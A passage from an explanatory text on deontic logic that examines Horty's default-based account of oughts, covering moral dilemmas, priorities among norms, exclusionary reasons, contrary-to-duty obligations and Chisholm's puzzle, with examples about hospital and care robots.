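A conditional ought may mention things that are not reasons. In the table manners example, "you ought to put your napkin on your lap, given asparagus" is true, although asparagus has nothing to do with napkins. So a defender of the ought operator cannot answer the objection by pointing out that O(R/drowning) mentions the drowning. Horty's own conditional oughts have the same defect, since O(napkin/asparagus) follows from his theory too. The information about reasons is in the defaults, and it is lost when one looks only at the oughts derived from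 them.

Defaults express the same reasons whether or not their conclusions contain an O. For example, drowning → O(R) gives the same reason as drowning → R. Other logics can represent reasons too. *Reason-based Deontic Logic* (Giordani 2020) presents a system in which obligations rest on reasons, designed to allow conflicts between reasons while avoiding conflicts between obligations. It combines the standard semantics with neighbourhood semantics, which assigns each world a collection of propositions instead of a single set of ideal worlds.

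How much a default explains also depends on how somebody wrote it. The norm about promises could equally be

⊤ → (if you promised, you hold the class)

where "if" is the classical conditional. Given the fact that you promised, this default yields the same ought, O(C). But its premise is ⊤, so on Horty's definition the reason is a sentence that is always true, and a machine that cited it would explain nothing. Designers who want explanations have to put the morally relevant consideration before the arrow, and the logic will not tell them if they fail to. Even then the explanation goes only one step back. The default says that a promise counts in favour of holding the class, but not why promises count.

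### One mechanism for facts and duties

Exceptions, truth values and explanation all speak for rules of some kind, and none of them speaks for leaving out the O. Parsimony does. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A machine that acts among people needs default reasoning about facts anyway.
2. The same reasoning, applied to norms, yields what ought to be done.
3. Other things being equal, one mechanism is better than two.
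4. So the designers should not add a separate logic of obligation.

The title of Horty's 1993 paper, "Deontic Logic as Founded on Nonmonotonic Logic", suggests some sympathy with this line of thought. But neither Parent nor Finlay and Schroeder mention parsimony when they report his reasons for preferring defaults. According to Parent, Horty's main point is that normative reasoning is defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn its conclusions. The parsimony argument is thus one that could be made on Horty's behalf, and he is not responsible for its weaknesses.

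The third premise has some support. Nair (2021) holds in *Deontic Logic and Ethics* that a formal theory's simplicity, explanatory power and coherence can be evidence for it, to be weighed with the arguments of moral philosophers. On this view, parsimony is some evidence but cannot settle the matter by itself. The first premise may fail if a robot forms its expectations with a learned statistical model. Such a robot may have no default rules about facts, so its designers would be building the default reasoner for the norms alone.

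How much one saves depends on what one counts.

Standard deontic logic adds one symbol to ordinary logic, the ought operator O. Horty's theory adds an arrow for defaults and a sign for ranking them, and it also needs names for defaults if the machine is to reason about priorities. O is then defined in the metalanguage, the language we use to talk about the theory, so the derivations don't use it. But anyone who wants to know what the machine ought to do still needs O, and must choose a definition of it for theories with several extensions.

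Horty's theory has no axioms about obligation, but several principles of standard deontic logic follow from his definition of obligation. An extension contains everything that follows logically from its members, so it contains every logical truth. The theory therefore implies that it ought to be the case that it either rains or does not rain. For the same reason, O(A and B) implies O(A).

That last principle is controversial. Nair discusses an example by the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, in which your former girlfriend invites you to her wedding. Accepting and behaving well would be best, declining second best, and accepting and misbehaving worst. You could easily behave well, but you would not. Possibilists say that you ought to accept, because the best thing you can do includes accepting. Actualists deny this, because if you accepted, the worst would happen. On the usual actualist test,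 you ought to do something if and only if its outcome is better than the outcome of not doing it. "Accept and behave" passes this test but "accept" fails, so an actualist can affirm O(accept and behave) and deny O(accept). Horty's definition does not permit this combination, so the theory is not neutral between the two camps, even though it does without axioms.

**Software.** A team that already has a program for computing extensions can also use it for norms, so it has one program to test instead of two. This is probably the most reliable benefit of leaving the operator out. The computation doesn't get easier, however. To check whether something holds in every extension, a program may have to solve a hard logical problem for each candidate set, and the number of candidate sets doubles with each new default. Parent shows that a version of his logic with an ought operator, but without the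 normality rules, is in the same complexity class as this skeptical kind of default reasoning.

### Which defaults are norms?

The second premise of the parsimony argument, that the same reasoning serves for norms, raises the most serious difficulty. Imagine that the hospital robot has these two defaults:

handover due → handover done

Friday → handover not done

The first is a norm and the second is a generalization about the staff, who tend to leave early on Fridays, but the notation doesn't distinguish them. On a Friday when a handover is due, we want the robot to conclude that the staff ought to do the handover and that they probably won't. Those conclusions are compatible, but the defaults express them as "done" and "not done", which contradict each other, so the theory has two extensions. On the conflict account, the staff then ought to do the handover and also ought not to do it, a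 moral dilemma that arises only from their habit of leaving early. On the disjunctive account, there is no ought either way.

Ranking the norm against the generalization does not help. The robot expects the handover to happen if the norm ranks higher, and fails to infer the duty every Friday if the generalization does. With the explicit encoding, the robot can conclude both O(done) and "not done", because these do not contradict each other.

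Designers who want to keep the operator-free encoding therefore have to mark which defaults are norms and keep them in a separate set from the other defaults. Parent also separates the two, because their exceptions differ. A penguin is an exception to the generalization that birds fly, and this makes it a less normal bird. Eating asparagus with your fingers is an exception to the norm against eating with your fingers, but it is no worse than eating something else with a fork. So Parent ranks worlds by one method for normality and by another for goodness. Horty's theory ranks defaults instead of worlds, so it doesn't need two such ranking methods, but it still needs to separate norms from other defaults because of cases like the handover.

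The natural procedure is then to apply the generalizations first, to establish the situation, and to apply the norms to the result. But if "handover not done" is part of that result, the norm is conflicted and the duty disappears again. The designers therefore have to leave out predictions about things that are up to the people concerned, and it is not always obvious which these are. In the wedding example, if they enter as a fact that you will misbehave if you accept, the norm "accept and behave" contradicts the facts. It then does not follow that you ought to accept, which is the actualist's verdict. If they leave the prediction out because your behaviour is up to you, it follows that you ought to accept, as the possibilist maintains. How the designers sort the defaults thus decides a question on which moral philosophers disagree.

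## What happens when two norms conflict?

In a 1945 lecture, Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had asked him for advice during the German occupation of France. The student's brother had died in the offensive of 1940, and he wanted to go to England and join the Free French forces. But his mother lived with him and had nobody else, and he could not both fight and look after her. If he ought to do each, he is in a moral dilemma, which standard deontic logic cannot describe without absurd results.

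### Deriving everything from a dilemma

Let A stand for "the student leaves for England". His duty to his country gives us OA, and his duty to his mother gives us O(not A). Let B be any other sentence, such as "the student robs a bank". Then:

1. OA (his duty to his country)
2. O(not A) (his duty to his mother)
3. O(A and not A) (from 1 and 2, by agglomeration)
4. If A and not A, then B (a theorem, because anything follows from a contradiction)
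5. O(if A and not A, then B) (from 4, because every theorem is obligatory)
6. OB (from 3 and 5, by axiom K)

Since B can be any sentence, the student ought to rob a bank and also ought not to rob one. Logicians call this deontic explosion.

Standard deontic logic has an axiom that OA rules out O(not A), so lines 1 and 2 contradict each other. Dropping that axiom doesn't make room for dilemmas, because the derivation never uses it. In terms of possible worlds, dropping it allows a world to have no ideal worlds. Every sentence then holds in all of them, in the empty sense in which all the children of a childless man are doctors, so everything ought to be the case.

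Anyone who accepts both of the student's oughts must therefore reject some other step, and line 3 is the obvious candidate. Van der Torre and Tan point out that it conflicts with the principle that "ought" implies "can", since nobody can both leave and not leave. Similarly, Giordani (2020) argues that if reasons can conflict, and there is never a reason to do something impossible, then having a reason to do each of two things doesn't always mean having a reason to do both.

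We can't give up agglomeration altogether, though. If you ought to feed the cat and you ought to lock the door, you ought to do both. The natural compromise is to join two oughts only when the result is consistent, but a dilemma then still generates every obligation if OA implies O(A or B), as the example about honouring your father showed. Van der Torre and Tan respond by letting a reasoner join oughts and then weaken the result, but not join oughts that have already been weakened. Default logic instead combines the norms while building an extension, before deriving any oughts.

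### The pond without a ranking

In the theory about the promised class and the drowning child, δ₂ (drowning → R) ranked above δ₁ (promise → C). Without this ranking, nothing defeats δ₁, so {δ₁} and {δ₂} are both stable and the theory has two extensions. In one, you hold the class and do not rescue the child (C and not R), and in the other, you rescue the child and do not hold the class (R and not C). A sentence ought to be the case on the conflict account if at least one extension contains it, and on the disjunctive account if both do.

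| Sentence | In the class extension? | In the rescue extension? | Ought, on the conflict account? | Ought, on the disjunctive account? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | yes | no | yes | no |
| R | no | yes | yes | no |
| not C | no | yes | yes | no |
| not R | yes | no | yes | no |
| C and R | no | no | no | no |
| neither C nor R | no | no | no | no |
| C or R | yes | yes | yes | yes |

On the conflict account, you ought to hold the class and you ought to rescue the child, but it is not the case that you ought to do both. You are in a moral dilemma, because whatever you do, you will fail to do something you ought to have done. On the disjunctive account, you ought to do one or the other, and doing either is enough, so there is no dilemma.

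The child's life clearly matters more than the class, but a default theory contains only what its designers entered. If they forget to rank the two norms, the theory treats them as if they were tied. On both accounts, a machine with this gap could hold the class while the child drowned and truthfully report that it had done something it ought to do.

### Which inferences survive

The conflict account gives up agglomeration, which blocks the derivation about Sartre's student at line 3. If A means that the student leaves, we can write his norms as "country occupied → A" and "mother alone → not A". He leaves in one extension and stays in the other. OA and O(not A) are both true, but no extension contains "A and not A" or "the student robs a bank".

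Agglomeration also fails in some cases where the two oughts are compatible. In the table, O(not C) and O(not R) both hold on the conflict account. You could satisfy both by going home, but no extension contains "neither C nor R", so it isn't true that you ought to do neither. This failure is welcome, because the reason not to hold the class is that you ought to rescue the child, and the reason not to rescue the child is that you ought to hold the class. Joining the two prohibitions would ignore these reasons.

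Axiom K fails as well. The rescue extension contains "not C", so it also contains "if you hold the class, you rob a bank", because a classical conditional with a false antecedent is true. The class extension contains C. Both sentences are therefore oughts, and K would imply that you ought to rob a bank. A weaker principle still holds. If A ought to be the case and B follows from A by logic alone, then B ought to be the case. The conflict account also still lets us join oughts that hold in the same extension. If the designers add a norm to switch off your phone, both extensions contain "you switch off your phone", so you ought to rescue the child and switch off your phone.

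The disjunctive account keeps agglomeration and K, and it keeps the axiom that rules out dilemmas as long as there is at least one extension and the facts are consistent. It avoids the explosion because lines 1 and 2 of the derivation are never true together. But a norm can now be triggered and undefeated without producing an ought of its own. Suppose the designers first enter only the norm about drowning, so you ought to rescue the child. Then they add the norm about promises and forget to rank it. On the disjunctive account, only "you ought to hold the class or rescue the child" is left, while on the conflict account you still ought to rescue the child and you also ought to hold the class.

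The strength of the disjunctive ought depends on how the designers phrase the norms. With the norms as written above, the student ought to leave or not leave, which he will do whatever happens. If the norms are instead "join the Free French" and "look after your mother", he ought to do one of those two things, which rules out, for example, going to England to open a restaurant.

### Are there real moral conflicts?

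Since both accounts are coherent, we cannot choose between them on logical grounds alone. Horty (2012) offers them as logics for two different intuitions about moral conflict. He also argues that the usual objections to such conflicts fail, sorting them into logical objections, conceptual objections, and those that treat reasons as moral forces.

The best-known logical objection to real conflicts between oughts combines agglomeration with "ought implies can". If you ought to hold the class and ought to rescue the child, then you ought to do both, so you can do both. But you can't, so at least one of the oughts was not real. In reply, the conflict account shows that one can reject agglomeration as a general principle and still have a precise logic of oughts that permits many useful inferences. Thomason singles out Horty's treatment of agglomeration as a place where the formal theory improves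 the philosophy.

Some philosophers who deny that moral dilemmas exist don't want to rely on agglomeration. Brink (1994), in *Moral conflict and its structure*, derives further paradoxes from principles he considers more secure. One argument that avoids agglomeration runs as follows. You ought to rescue the child. Holding the class would prevent this, so you ought not to hold it, and holding it would therefore be wrong. But you also ought to hold the class, and surely an act can't be both obligatory and wrong.

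A defender of the conflict account has to accept every step except the last, since O(C) and O(not C) both appear in the table. Insisting that no act is both obligatory and wrong amounts to denying that dilemmas exist, so the argument will persuade few people who believe in them. But it does show that, on their view, you are obliged to hold the class and also not permitted to hold it, since permission is the absence of an obligation to refrain. The same goes for the rescue. A robot built to treat every "ought not" as a veto would neither hold the class nor carry out the rescue.

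Brink accepts that some conflicts have no solution, but denies that they are dilemmas. In his view, the only all-things-considered obligation in such a case is to satisfy one or the other of the conflicting obligations. This is close to the disjunctive account. According to Thomason, Horty constructs a formal model of Brink's view and finds cases where it does not yield the desired conclusions. Thomason thinks this would be nearly impossible to notice without the models.

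An informal method that compares obligations in pairs can miss conflicts. Suppose you have made three appointments and have time for any two but not all three. No pair conflicts, so we would wrongly conclude that you ought to keep all three. A default theory of this case has three extensions, each containing a different pair of appointments. On the disjunctive account, you ought to keep at least two.

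Conceptual objections to dilemmas appeal to the meaning of "ought, all things considered". On this view, considering everything should lead to a single verdict, so two incompatible verdicts show that we have not finished. One might add that the student has two *prima facie* duties, which hold unless something outweighs them, and that believers in dilemmas mistake these for final oughts. But the conflict account distinguishes *prima facie* duties from final oughts. With the ranking in place, the promise was still a reason to hold the class, but it did not produce an ought on either account. Only norms that survive comparison with all the others produce oughts, and more than one may survive. Thomason finds Horty convincing on this point, even for all-things-considered oughts.

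The last kind of objection compares reasons to physical forces. If two equal forces push a cart in opposite directions, the cart stays still. Likewise, two equal and opposed reasons should cancel out and leave no ought on either side. In Horty's theory, however, a default defeats another only if it ranks higher, so equally strong defaults don't cancel. The comparison with forces therefore assumes that equal reasons cancel, which is what it is meant to show.

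The analogy with forces also fits Sartre's student badly. If his two duties balanced exactly, any small addition to one of them should settle the matter. But if his mother catches a cold, he has a little more reason to stay and is no less torn. His duties may not be comparable in strength, whereas forces along a line always are. Horty's ranking can leave two defaults unranked, but it doesn't record whether they are equal or incomparable.

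This shows that we can describe moral dilemmas without contradiction, not that they exist. A common argument that they do exist, which Bernard Williams made famous, is that decent people feel regret whichever way they choose. But this regret does not favour the conflict account over the disjunctive one, because it may show only that the unmet consideration was a reason. You owed the students an apology even when the rescue outranked the class and there was no dilemma.

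### When the ranking is itself a conclusion

Many apparent ties disappear once we know which norm takes precedence, and the precedence often depends on the circumstances. So far the ranking has been part of the input and has stayed the same whatever happens. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* calls this a fixed priority default theory. In a *variable priority* default theory, the ranking depends on further defaults, as it did for the hospital robot with its conflicting instructions. If the ward has told the robot to deliver a drug now and the pharmacy has told it not to, the defaults are:

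δ₁: ward's instruction → deliver

δ₂: pharmacy's instruction → not deliver

δ₃: medicine → δ₁ < δ₂

δ₄: emergency → δ₂ < δ₁

The facts include both instructions, the statement that the drug is a medicine, the ranking δ₃ < δ₄, and the principle that no default ranks both above and below another.

To test a scenario, we work out which ranking follows from the facts and the scenario's own conclusions, then use that ranking to see which defaults are defeated. On an ordinary day, δ₄ is not triggered. The scenario {δ₂, δ₃} implies that the pharmacy's instruction ranks higher. On this ranking δ₂ defeats δ₁, so the scenario is stable and the robot ought not to deliver the drug. In an emergency, δ₄ is triggered and defeats δ₃. The stable scenario is now {δ₁, δ₄}, and the robot ought to deliver the drug.

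The robot could do this only because the designers had entered δ₃ < δ₄. Without that fact, an emergency would again produce two extensions, because the robot would have two incompatible rankings and no way to choose between them. Variable priorities move the conflict from the norms to their rankings, and somebody still has to settle it at some level.

They can also produce a theory with no extension at all. Imagine that the ward and the pharmacy are both very modest. The ward asks for the drug but adds that the pharmacy's word should count for more. The pharmacy asks the robot to wait but adds that the ward's word should count for more. As defaults:

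δ₁: ward's instruction → deliver, and δ₁ < δ₂

δ₂: pharmacy's instruction → not deliver, and δ₂ < δ₁

If the robot relies on only one of δ₁ and δ₂, it concludes that the other ranks higher, which defeats the one it relied on. It can't rely on both, because they contradict each other, and it can't rely on neither, because then nothing blocks them. No scenario is stable, so there are no extensions. On the conflict account, nothing ought to be the case. On the disjunctive account, everything ought to be, because when there are no extensions, every sentence trivially belongs to all of them. A program that uses variable priorities should therefore check that an extension exists before it reports any oughts.

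### Exclusion

Sometimes a consideration loses its influence without being outweighed. Suppose you are marking an exam, and one of the candidates is a friend. His answers are weak. Friendship is normally a reason to help people, but an examiner should leave it out of account. The philosopher Joseph Raz called a reason to disregard other reasons an *exclusionary* reason. Horty adds such reasons to his theory by allowing defaults to conclude that another default is out of consideration:

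δ₁: weak answers → fail

δ₂: friend → pass

δ₃: examiner → Out(δ₂)

A default is now triggered only if its premise holds and the scenario does not imply that it is out. Because you are the examiner, δ₃ removes δ₂. The only stable scenario is {δ₁, δ₃}, so you ought to fail your friend.

If the designers dropped δ₃ and ranked δ₁ above δ₂ instead, you would also have to fail him. But suppose the office loses his exam paper, so you have no evidence of weak answers. With only the ranking, nothing opposes δ₂, and you ought to pass him because he is your friend. With the exclusion, the friendship still doesn't count, and the theory contains no ought about his grade. A friendship that is merely outweighed by the weak answers is also still a reason to pass him, whereas an excluded friendship is no reason at all on Horty's definition, because only the premise of a triggered default is a reason.

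Exclusion in this simple form is risky because it ignores the strength of defaults. If a designer adds a default that examiners disregard whatever happens outside the window, it removes the norm about drowning children along with friendship. *Reasons as Defaults* asks whether a weaker default should be able to exclude a stronger one, and whether excluding a default should also exclude every default ranked below it.

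Other logics of reasons cover less of this subject. *Variable Priorities and Exclusionary Reasons in Input/Output Logic* (2018) compares Horty's framework with Hansen's and with that of Parent and van der Torre, and describes Horty's as broader because it covers both the relative strength of reasons and which reasons to consider at all.

### Choosing between extensions

Rankings and exclusions reduce the number of extensions, but they may still leave two. The agent is then in much the same position as the student Sartre told to choose for himself, because Horty's definitions don't settle what it should do. On the conflict account, it has oughts that it can't all satisfy, and on the disjunctive account, it ought to do one of two things, but the account doesn't determine which.

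Thomason raises this problem at the end of his review. A planning agent may produce several coherent plans, much as a default theory may have several extensions. He concludes that neither the credulous nor the skeptical approach is suitable for handling these "practical extensions". The credulous approach accepts any one of them, but some may be better than others, so the agent needs a reasoned way to choose. The skeptical approach keeps only what all the plans share, which is probably not a coherent plan and so can't give the agent the specific intention it needs.

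The agent should at least choose a whole extension. If it picked from the list of oughts one at a time, it might select "not C" and "not R" and claim to have satisfied two oughts, although it had broken both norms. To choose between extensions, it could consider cost, draw lots or ask a human being. If a designer settled the matter by adding an arbitrary ranking to the theory, the machine would conclude that one of the norms outranks the other, which is a moral claim that nobody has defended. If the choice takes place outside the theory, the machine can still report that it had equally good grounds for doing something else.

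The agent also has to stick to its choice. The facts that produced the two extensions still hold at the next step, so a robot that chose between them at random at every step could walk back and forth between the pond and the classroom until the child drowned.

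## Can the encoding tell a broken norm from one that does not apply?

So far the agent could still do what each norm required, at least if we take the norms one at a time. A machine that acts among people will also meet norms that somebody has already broken. Suppose the norm is not to lie, and someone has lied. The set W contains only "lie", and the set D contains only

δ₁: ⊤ → not lie

The condition of δ₁ always holds, so δ₁ is triggered. The facts contradict its conclusion, so it is also conflicted in every scenario. The only proper scenario is therefore the empty one, and its extension contains "lie" and its logical consequences. Under Horty's definition, a sentence ought to be the case if it belongs to the extension. So the lie ought to have been told, and it is not true that it ought not to have been told. There is only one extension, so the conflict account and the disjunctive account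 give the same result. Giving δ₁ a higher priority does not change this, because no priority lets a default contradict the facts.

Compare a real exception. A murderer asks where your friend is hiding, and the designers think that you ought to lie to him. They add a second default and rank it above the first:

δ₂: murderer → lie

| Facts in W | Status of "do not lie" | Does O(lie) follow? | Does O(not lie) follow? |
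|---|---|---|---|
| none | binding | no | yes |
| lie | conflicted | yes | no |
| murderer | defeated | yes | no |

The last two rows have the same oughts, so a machine that uses only the derived oughts cannot distinguish an ordinary liar from someone who lied to save a friend.

The problem also arises when no norm is broken. The same definition implies that the child in the pond ought to be drowning, and that if you told the truth, you ought to have told the truth, even if the theory contains no norm about lying. The definition therefore can't distinguish obeying a norm from merely doing something.

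Hansen answered a similar complaint by saying that such an ought only describes what is true if you satisfy every imperative that applies in the circumstances. This is plausible for the blow in "if you hit someone, apologise to him", because his example contains no imperative about hitting. But the theory here contains a norm that forbids the circumstance itself.

One could also defend the definition as advice about what to do next, since advice against a lie already told is pointless. But a default theory has no tenses, so "lie" could also describe what an agent is about to do. An agent that decides to lie and enters that decision among the facts is then free of the norm. In *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, Prakken and Sergot accept that agents treat some things as settled when they deliberate. When you decide how to do something, you assume that you will do it. They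 add that whoever issues the norms need not accept your choice of what to treat as settled.

### Leaving the facts out

The problem gets worse with conditional oughts. We evaluate O(Y/X) by adding X to the facts, so X is always in the extension. O(X/X) therefore holds for every X, which means, for example, that you ought to lie given that you lie.

This principle is unobjectionable for reasoning about the world. If we are given that Tweety is a penguin, we can conclude that Tweety is a penguin. An inference relation is called *reflexive* if every premise is among its conclusions. Default reasoning about facts should be reflexive, but reasoning about what ought to be should not. Horty's definition uses one relation for both purposes, so it cannot have the right property for each. The conflict does not show up with van Fraassen's unconditional imperatives and an empty set of facts W, because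 there are no premises to reappear as oughts. It does show up once norms have conditions, since something in W normally has to meet those conditions. So the success of the translation from imperatives to defaults is a poor guide to how well the method works for ordinary norms.

Operator-based logics can have the same problem. Parent and van der Torre (2017), in *Detachment in Normative Systems*, observe that many traditional deontic logics also contain the principle that A is obligatory given A. Its defenders have dismissed it as a harmless borderline case. Parent and van der Torre object that in such a logic "you ought not to lie, given that you lie" can never be true, so the obligation disappears exactly when somebody breaks it. However, if "ought" refers to the best of all worlds, the unconditional O(not lie) remains true after the lie, because what happens in the actual world does not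 change which worlds are best. Horty's unconditional ought depends on W, so it disappears after the lie.

We could keep the facts out of the list of oughts by saying that Y ought to be the case if Y follows from the conclusions of the defaults in the proper scenario, without using W. We have to exclude everything that relies on a fact, not just the sentences in W. If you promised to hold a class, the extension also contains "you promised and you hold the class". That sentence does not follow from the facts alone, so it would stay on the list if we removed only the facts, and if it ought to be the case then so should the promise.

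In the lie example, the proper scenario contains no defaults, so only logical truths ought to be the case. This repair removes the absurd O(lie), but it does not restore the true ought, O(not lie), because δ₁ is still conflicted.

It also has drawbacks. One earlier norm was that if you have a cold, you stay in bed or wear a scarf. If you have a cold and are not staying in bed, you ought to wear a scarf, but we can draw this conclusion only by combining the norm with the fact that you are up. Without that fact, we get only that you ought to stay in bed or wear a scarf, which is no help to someone who is already up. The relation between facts and oughts is also no longer reflexive, so results about ordinary default inference don't automatically carry over.

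The other repair leaves the facts as they are and marks the normative conclusions instead, so "Lie" and "O(not lie)" can belong to the same extension. But this is the explicit encoding, default reasoning in the standard deontic language, which Prakken proposed in 1996. It keeps the defaults but reintroduces an ought operator.

### Violations and exceptions

In *Contrary-to-duty obligations*, Prakken and Sergot (1996) argue that nonmonotonic methods are inadequate for broken norms because they cannot distinguish between a norm that gives way and a norm that someone violates. Their later paper illustrates this with the rules for a holiday cottage:

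1. The cottage must not have a fence.
2. Any fence that it does have must be white.
3. A cottage by the sea may have a fence.

Rule 3 is an exception to rule 1, so you do nothing wrong by having a fence if your cottage is by the sea. Rule 2 is a contrary-to-duty norm, which sets out what to do once somebody has broken rule 1. If your cottage is inland and has a white fence, you comply with rule 2 but still violate rule 1, and you have to pay any fine for violating it. We cannot explain why you owe the fine using a logic in which rule 2 overrides rule 1.

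Treating the duty not to have a fence as earlier than the duty to paint it does not help, because both rules concern the state of the cottage at a single moment. In an example by the philosopher James Forrester, which Prakken and Sergot also discuss, you ought not to kill, but if you kill, you ought to kill gently. Distinguishing times does not help here either, because the gentle killing and the breach of the first norm are one event.

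A designer could easily confuse the two kinds of rule. Defaults for exceptions usually rank the more specific rule higher, as with asparagus. Rule 2 is more specific than rule 1, because it applies only to cottages with a fence, and its conclusion contradicts rule 1, because a white fence is a fence. So a program that ranks defaults by specificity will treat rule 2 as an exception. Parent and van der Torre point out a mechanical test for telling the two kinds apart. The condition of a contrary-to-duty norm ("there is a fence") contradicts what the first norm requires, whereas the condition of an exception ("the cottage is by the sea") does not.

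Not everyone agrees that a broken norm differs in kind from one that does not apply. Governatori and Rotolo (2006) treat a contrary-to-duty norm as a special kind of exception, but they introduce a new logical connective to express that the second obligation repairs the breach of the first. This suggests that an ordinary exception, which leaves nothing to repair, would not have been enough.

Default theories do get one thing right about broken norms, which is that breaking one does not release you from the others. If you have killed someone, the default against killing is conflicted, but a default against smoking remains as binding as before. Prakken and Sergot think that a lawmaker who regulates violations has to respect the other norms in force. Unrelated defaults carry over to the situation after a breach without extra work, but Prakken and Sergot found it hard to build a logic in which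 unrelated obligations do the same, and they report that their first attempt allowed undesirable inferences.

### Could a program detect the breach?

Calculating the extension produces more information than the oughts alone. In the table above, the norm against lying is conflicted after the ordinary lie and defeated in the murderer case. A program could therefore report a violation whenever the facts contradict the conclusion of a default that is triggered and not defeated.

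This works for the cottage if we encode it carefully. Rule 3 only permits a fence, so "sea → fence" would be too strong. We can use an exclusion instead, as with the examiner and his friend:

δ₁: ⊤ → no fence

δ₂: fence → white fence

δ₃: sea → Out(δ₁)

We must not rank δ₂ above δ₁. For an inland cottage with a fence, δ₁ is triggered, undefeated and contradicted by the facts, so the program reports a violation. For a cottage by the sea, δ₃ excludes δ₁, so the program reports no violation. In both cases the theory still implies that the fence ought to be white.

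Horty's definition of defeat, however, can make a broken norm look like one that does not apply. Under this definition, a default is defeated if the conclusion of a triggered, higher-ranked default, together with the facts, implies that the first default's conclusion is false. Once "lie" is among the facts, they imply on their own that "not lie" is false, so any triggered, higher-ranked default counts as defeating the norm against lying, even if it has nothing to do with lying. If a child is drowning nearby, for example, a higher-ranked default to rescue the child would lead the program to excuse the lie. To avoid this, the program has to remove the lie from the facts before checking for defeat.

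A broken default can also continue to defeat others. Parent and van der Torre describe a child's bicycle standing unattended in the street. You ought not to take it. Then an elderly neighbour collapses, and you ought to take the bicycle and go for help. As defaults, with the second ranked higher:

δ₁: ⊤ → not take

δ₂: collapse → take and help

Suppose that you are not going to help, and that this is among the facts. The second default is now conflicted, so it yields no ought. But it is still triggered, so it still defeats δ₁, and there is no ought about the bicycle at all. Someone who ignores the neighbour may take the bicycle for a ride. Parent and van der Torre think that the prohibition plainly remains in this case. (They do not claim that an overridden norm always returns when the overriding one is broken, and they mention reasoning under uncertainty as a case where it may not.)

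A violation detector of this kind is possible, but it needs its own definition of defeat. It would also inspect the theory from outside, so no other default could use its report that someone broke δ₁ as a condition unless the designers added names for defaults and a way to write "δ₁ has been violated" to the language.

### Chisholm's puzzle

The best-known test for logics of broken norms comes from a 1963 paper by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. It has four sentences:

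1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

The sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. Let H stand for "Jones goes and helps" and N for "Jones notifies them". The most natural translation into standard deontic logic is

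OH; O(if H, then N); if not H, then O(not N); not H

The first two sentences imply ON by axiom K, and the last two imply O(not N). Standard deontic logic doesn't allow both, so the translation is inconsistent. Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum, in *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems*, show that the obvious alternatives fail too, because each makes one of the four sentences redundant. If we write the third sentence as O(if not H, then not N), it follows from OH. If we write the second as "if H, then ON", it follows from the fact that Jones does not go.

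In the operator-free encoding, W contains "not H", and the defaults are

δ₁: ⊤ → H

δ₂: H → N

δ₃: not H → not N

The fact that Jones does not go triggers δ₃ and conflicts with δ₁. No consistent scenario triggers δ₂. The only proper scenario is {δ₃}, so the extension contains "not H" and "not N".

The encoding partly succeeds. The theory is consistent, has no redundant defaults, and correctly implies that Jones ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming. If we remove "not H" from the facts, the proper scenario is {δ₁, δ₂}, so he ought to go and to tell them. But with "not H" included, the theory no longer implies that he ought to help. Worse, it implies O(not H), which means he ought to stay at home. If the neighbours complain, a machine that relies on these oughts would have to conclude that he did everything he ought to have done.

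In the explicit encoding, the facts are the same and the defaults are

δ₁: ⊤ → OH

δ₂: H → ON

δ₃: not H → O(not N)

Now nothing blocks δ₁, because "Jones ought to go" is consistent with "Jones does not go". The default δ₂ is not triggered, since its condition is that he goes. The extension contains "not H", OH and O(not N), so the duty remains even though Jones has broken it, and O(not H) does not follow. The lie example is handled correctly for the same reason. The rule ⊤ → O(not lie) and the fact "lie" give an extension with both "lie" and O(not lie), which together describe a violation.

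But standard deontic logic also has agglomeration. From OH and O(not N), it follows that O(H and not N), which means that Jones ought to go and help without telling anyone. Each premise is true taken alone. He ought to have gone, and as things are he ought not to announce a visit. The conclusion, however, would be bad advice if Jones asked what he ought to do, because he could follow it only by turning up unannounced, which the second norm is there to prevent. The conflict account of the ought does not block the inference, because it only rules out joining oughts from different extensions, and these two are in the same one.

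One can block it by distinguishing several operators. Meyer and colleagues index each obligation to its frame of reference, as in O₁H and O₃(not N). Obligations with different indices cannot be joined, and they can contradict each other without making the theory inconsistent. Prakken and Sergot similarly relate obligations to a context, so the second obligation holds relative to a situation in which Jones is not going.

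The cottage example shows that this refinement is necessary. With the explicit encoding and a single operator, rules 1 and 2 yield O(no fence) and O(white fence). A white fence is a fence, so O(white fence) implies O(fence), which is inconsistent with O(no fence) in standard deontic logic, and the two defaults conflict. If they are unranked, there are two extensions, and the duty not to have a fence is lost on the disjunctive account. If the more specific default is ranked higher, it defeats the other, and the encoding again records no violation. The problem does not arise in Chisholm's puzzle because telling people and helping them are separate acts, so the two duties are compatible. Adding an O is therefore enough for the lie and for Jones's duty to help, but not for every broken norm.

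### When does a machine need to represent violations?

All of this matters only if a machine has to keep track of broken norms. Meyer and colleagues offer a criterion for when it does, which they developed for databases and other information systems. They distinguish *hard* constraints, which the world never violates, from *soft* constraints, which it can. A person's age never decreases, so a system should reject any records that show a decrease. A borrower ought to return a library book within three weeks and a bank balance ought not to be negative, but people break both rules, so the system must be able to store a violation and recognise it as one. Meyer and colleagues argue for using deontic logic because soft constraints need to be specified.

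By this criterion, a lift that cannot move with its doors open needs no logic of obligation, because its designers have made the forbidden behaviour impossible. A machine that only has to choose its own next action might also manage without one. But a care robot that reminds patients to take their medicine has to represent that a patient ought to have taken it but has not. Contrary-to-duty norms are common in technical settings too. Meyer and colleagues give a version of Chisholm's puzzle in which there should be no error, there should be a warning if there is an error, there should be no warning if there is none, and there is an error. A designer who cannot express these four statements consistently cannot specify how a system should behave when something goes wrong.

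Does the criterion show that a machine needs an ought *operator*? Meyer and colleagues themselves use a special sentence V, which means that a violation has occurred. In their library, a violation of the rule about returning books triggers an obligation to pay two dollars. They also define a forbidden action as one that leads to a state in which V is true, adapting an idea of the logician Alan Ross Anderson. A designer could borrow V and write the norm against lying as a default without an O:

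δ₁: lie → V

If someone lies, the extension contains V. If the liar was talking to a murderer, a second default can exclude δ₁, and V does not follow. The theory therefore distinguishes a broken norm from one that does not apply. Other defaults can use V as a condition, for example to require an apology.

However, V means that somebody has broken a norm, so the designers have replaced one normative symbol with another. They also have to stop deriving the oughts from the extension, because V is in it, and on Horty's definition that means there *ought* to have been a violation. Since δ₁ no longer concludes "not lie", it does not guide an agent unless another part of the machine is built to avoid V.

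### Input/output logic

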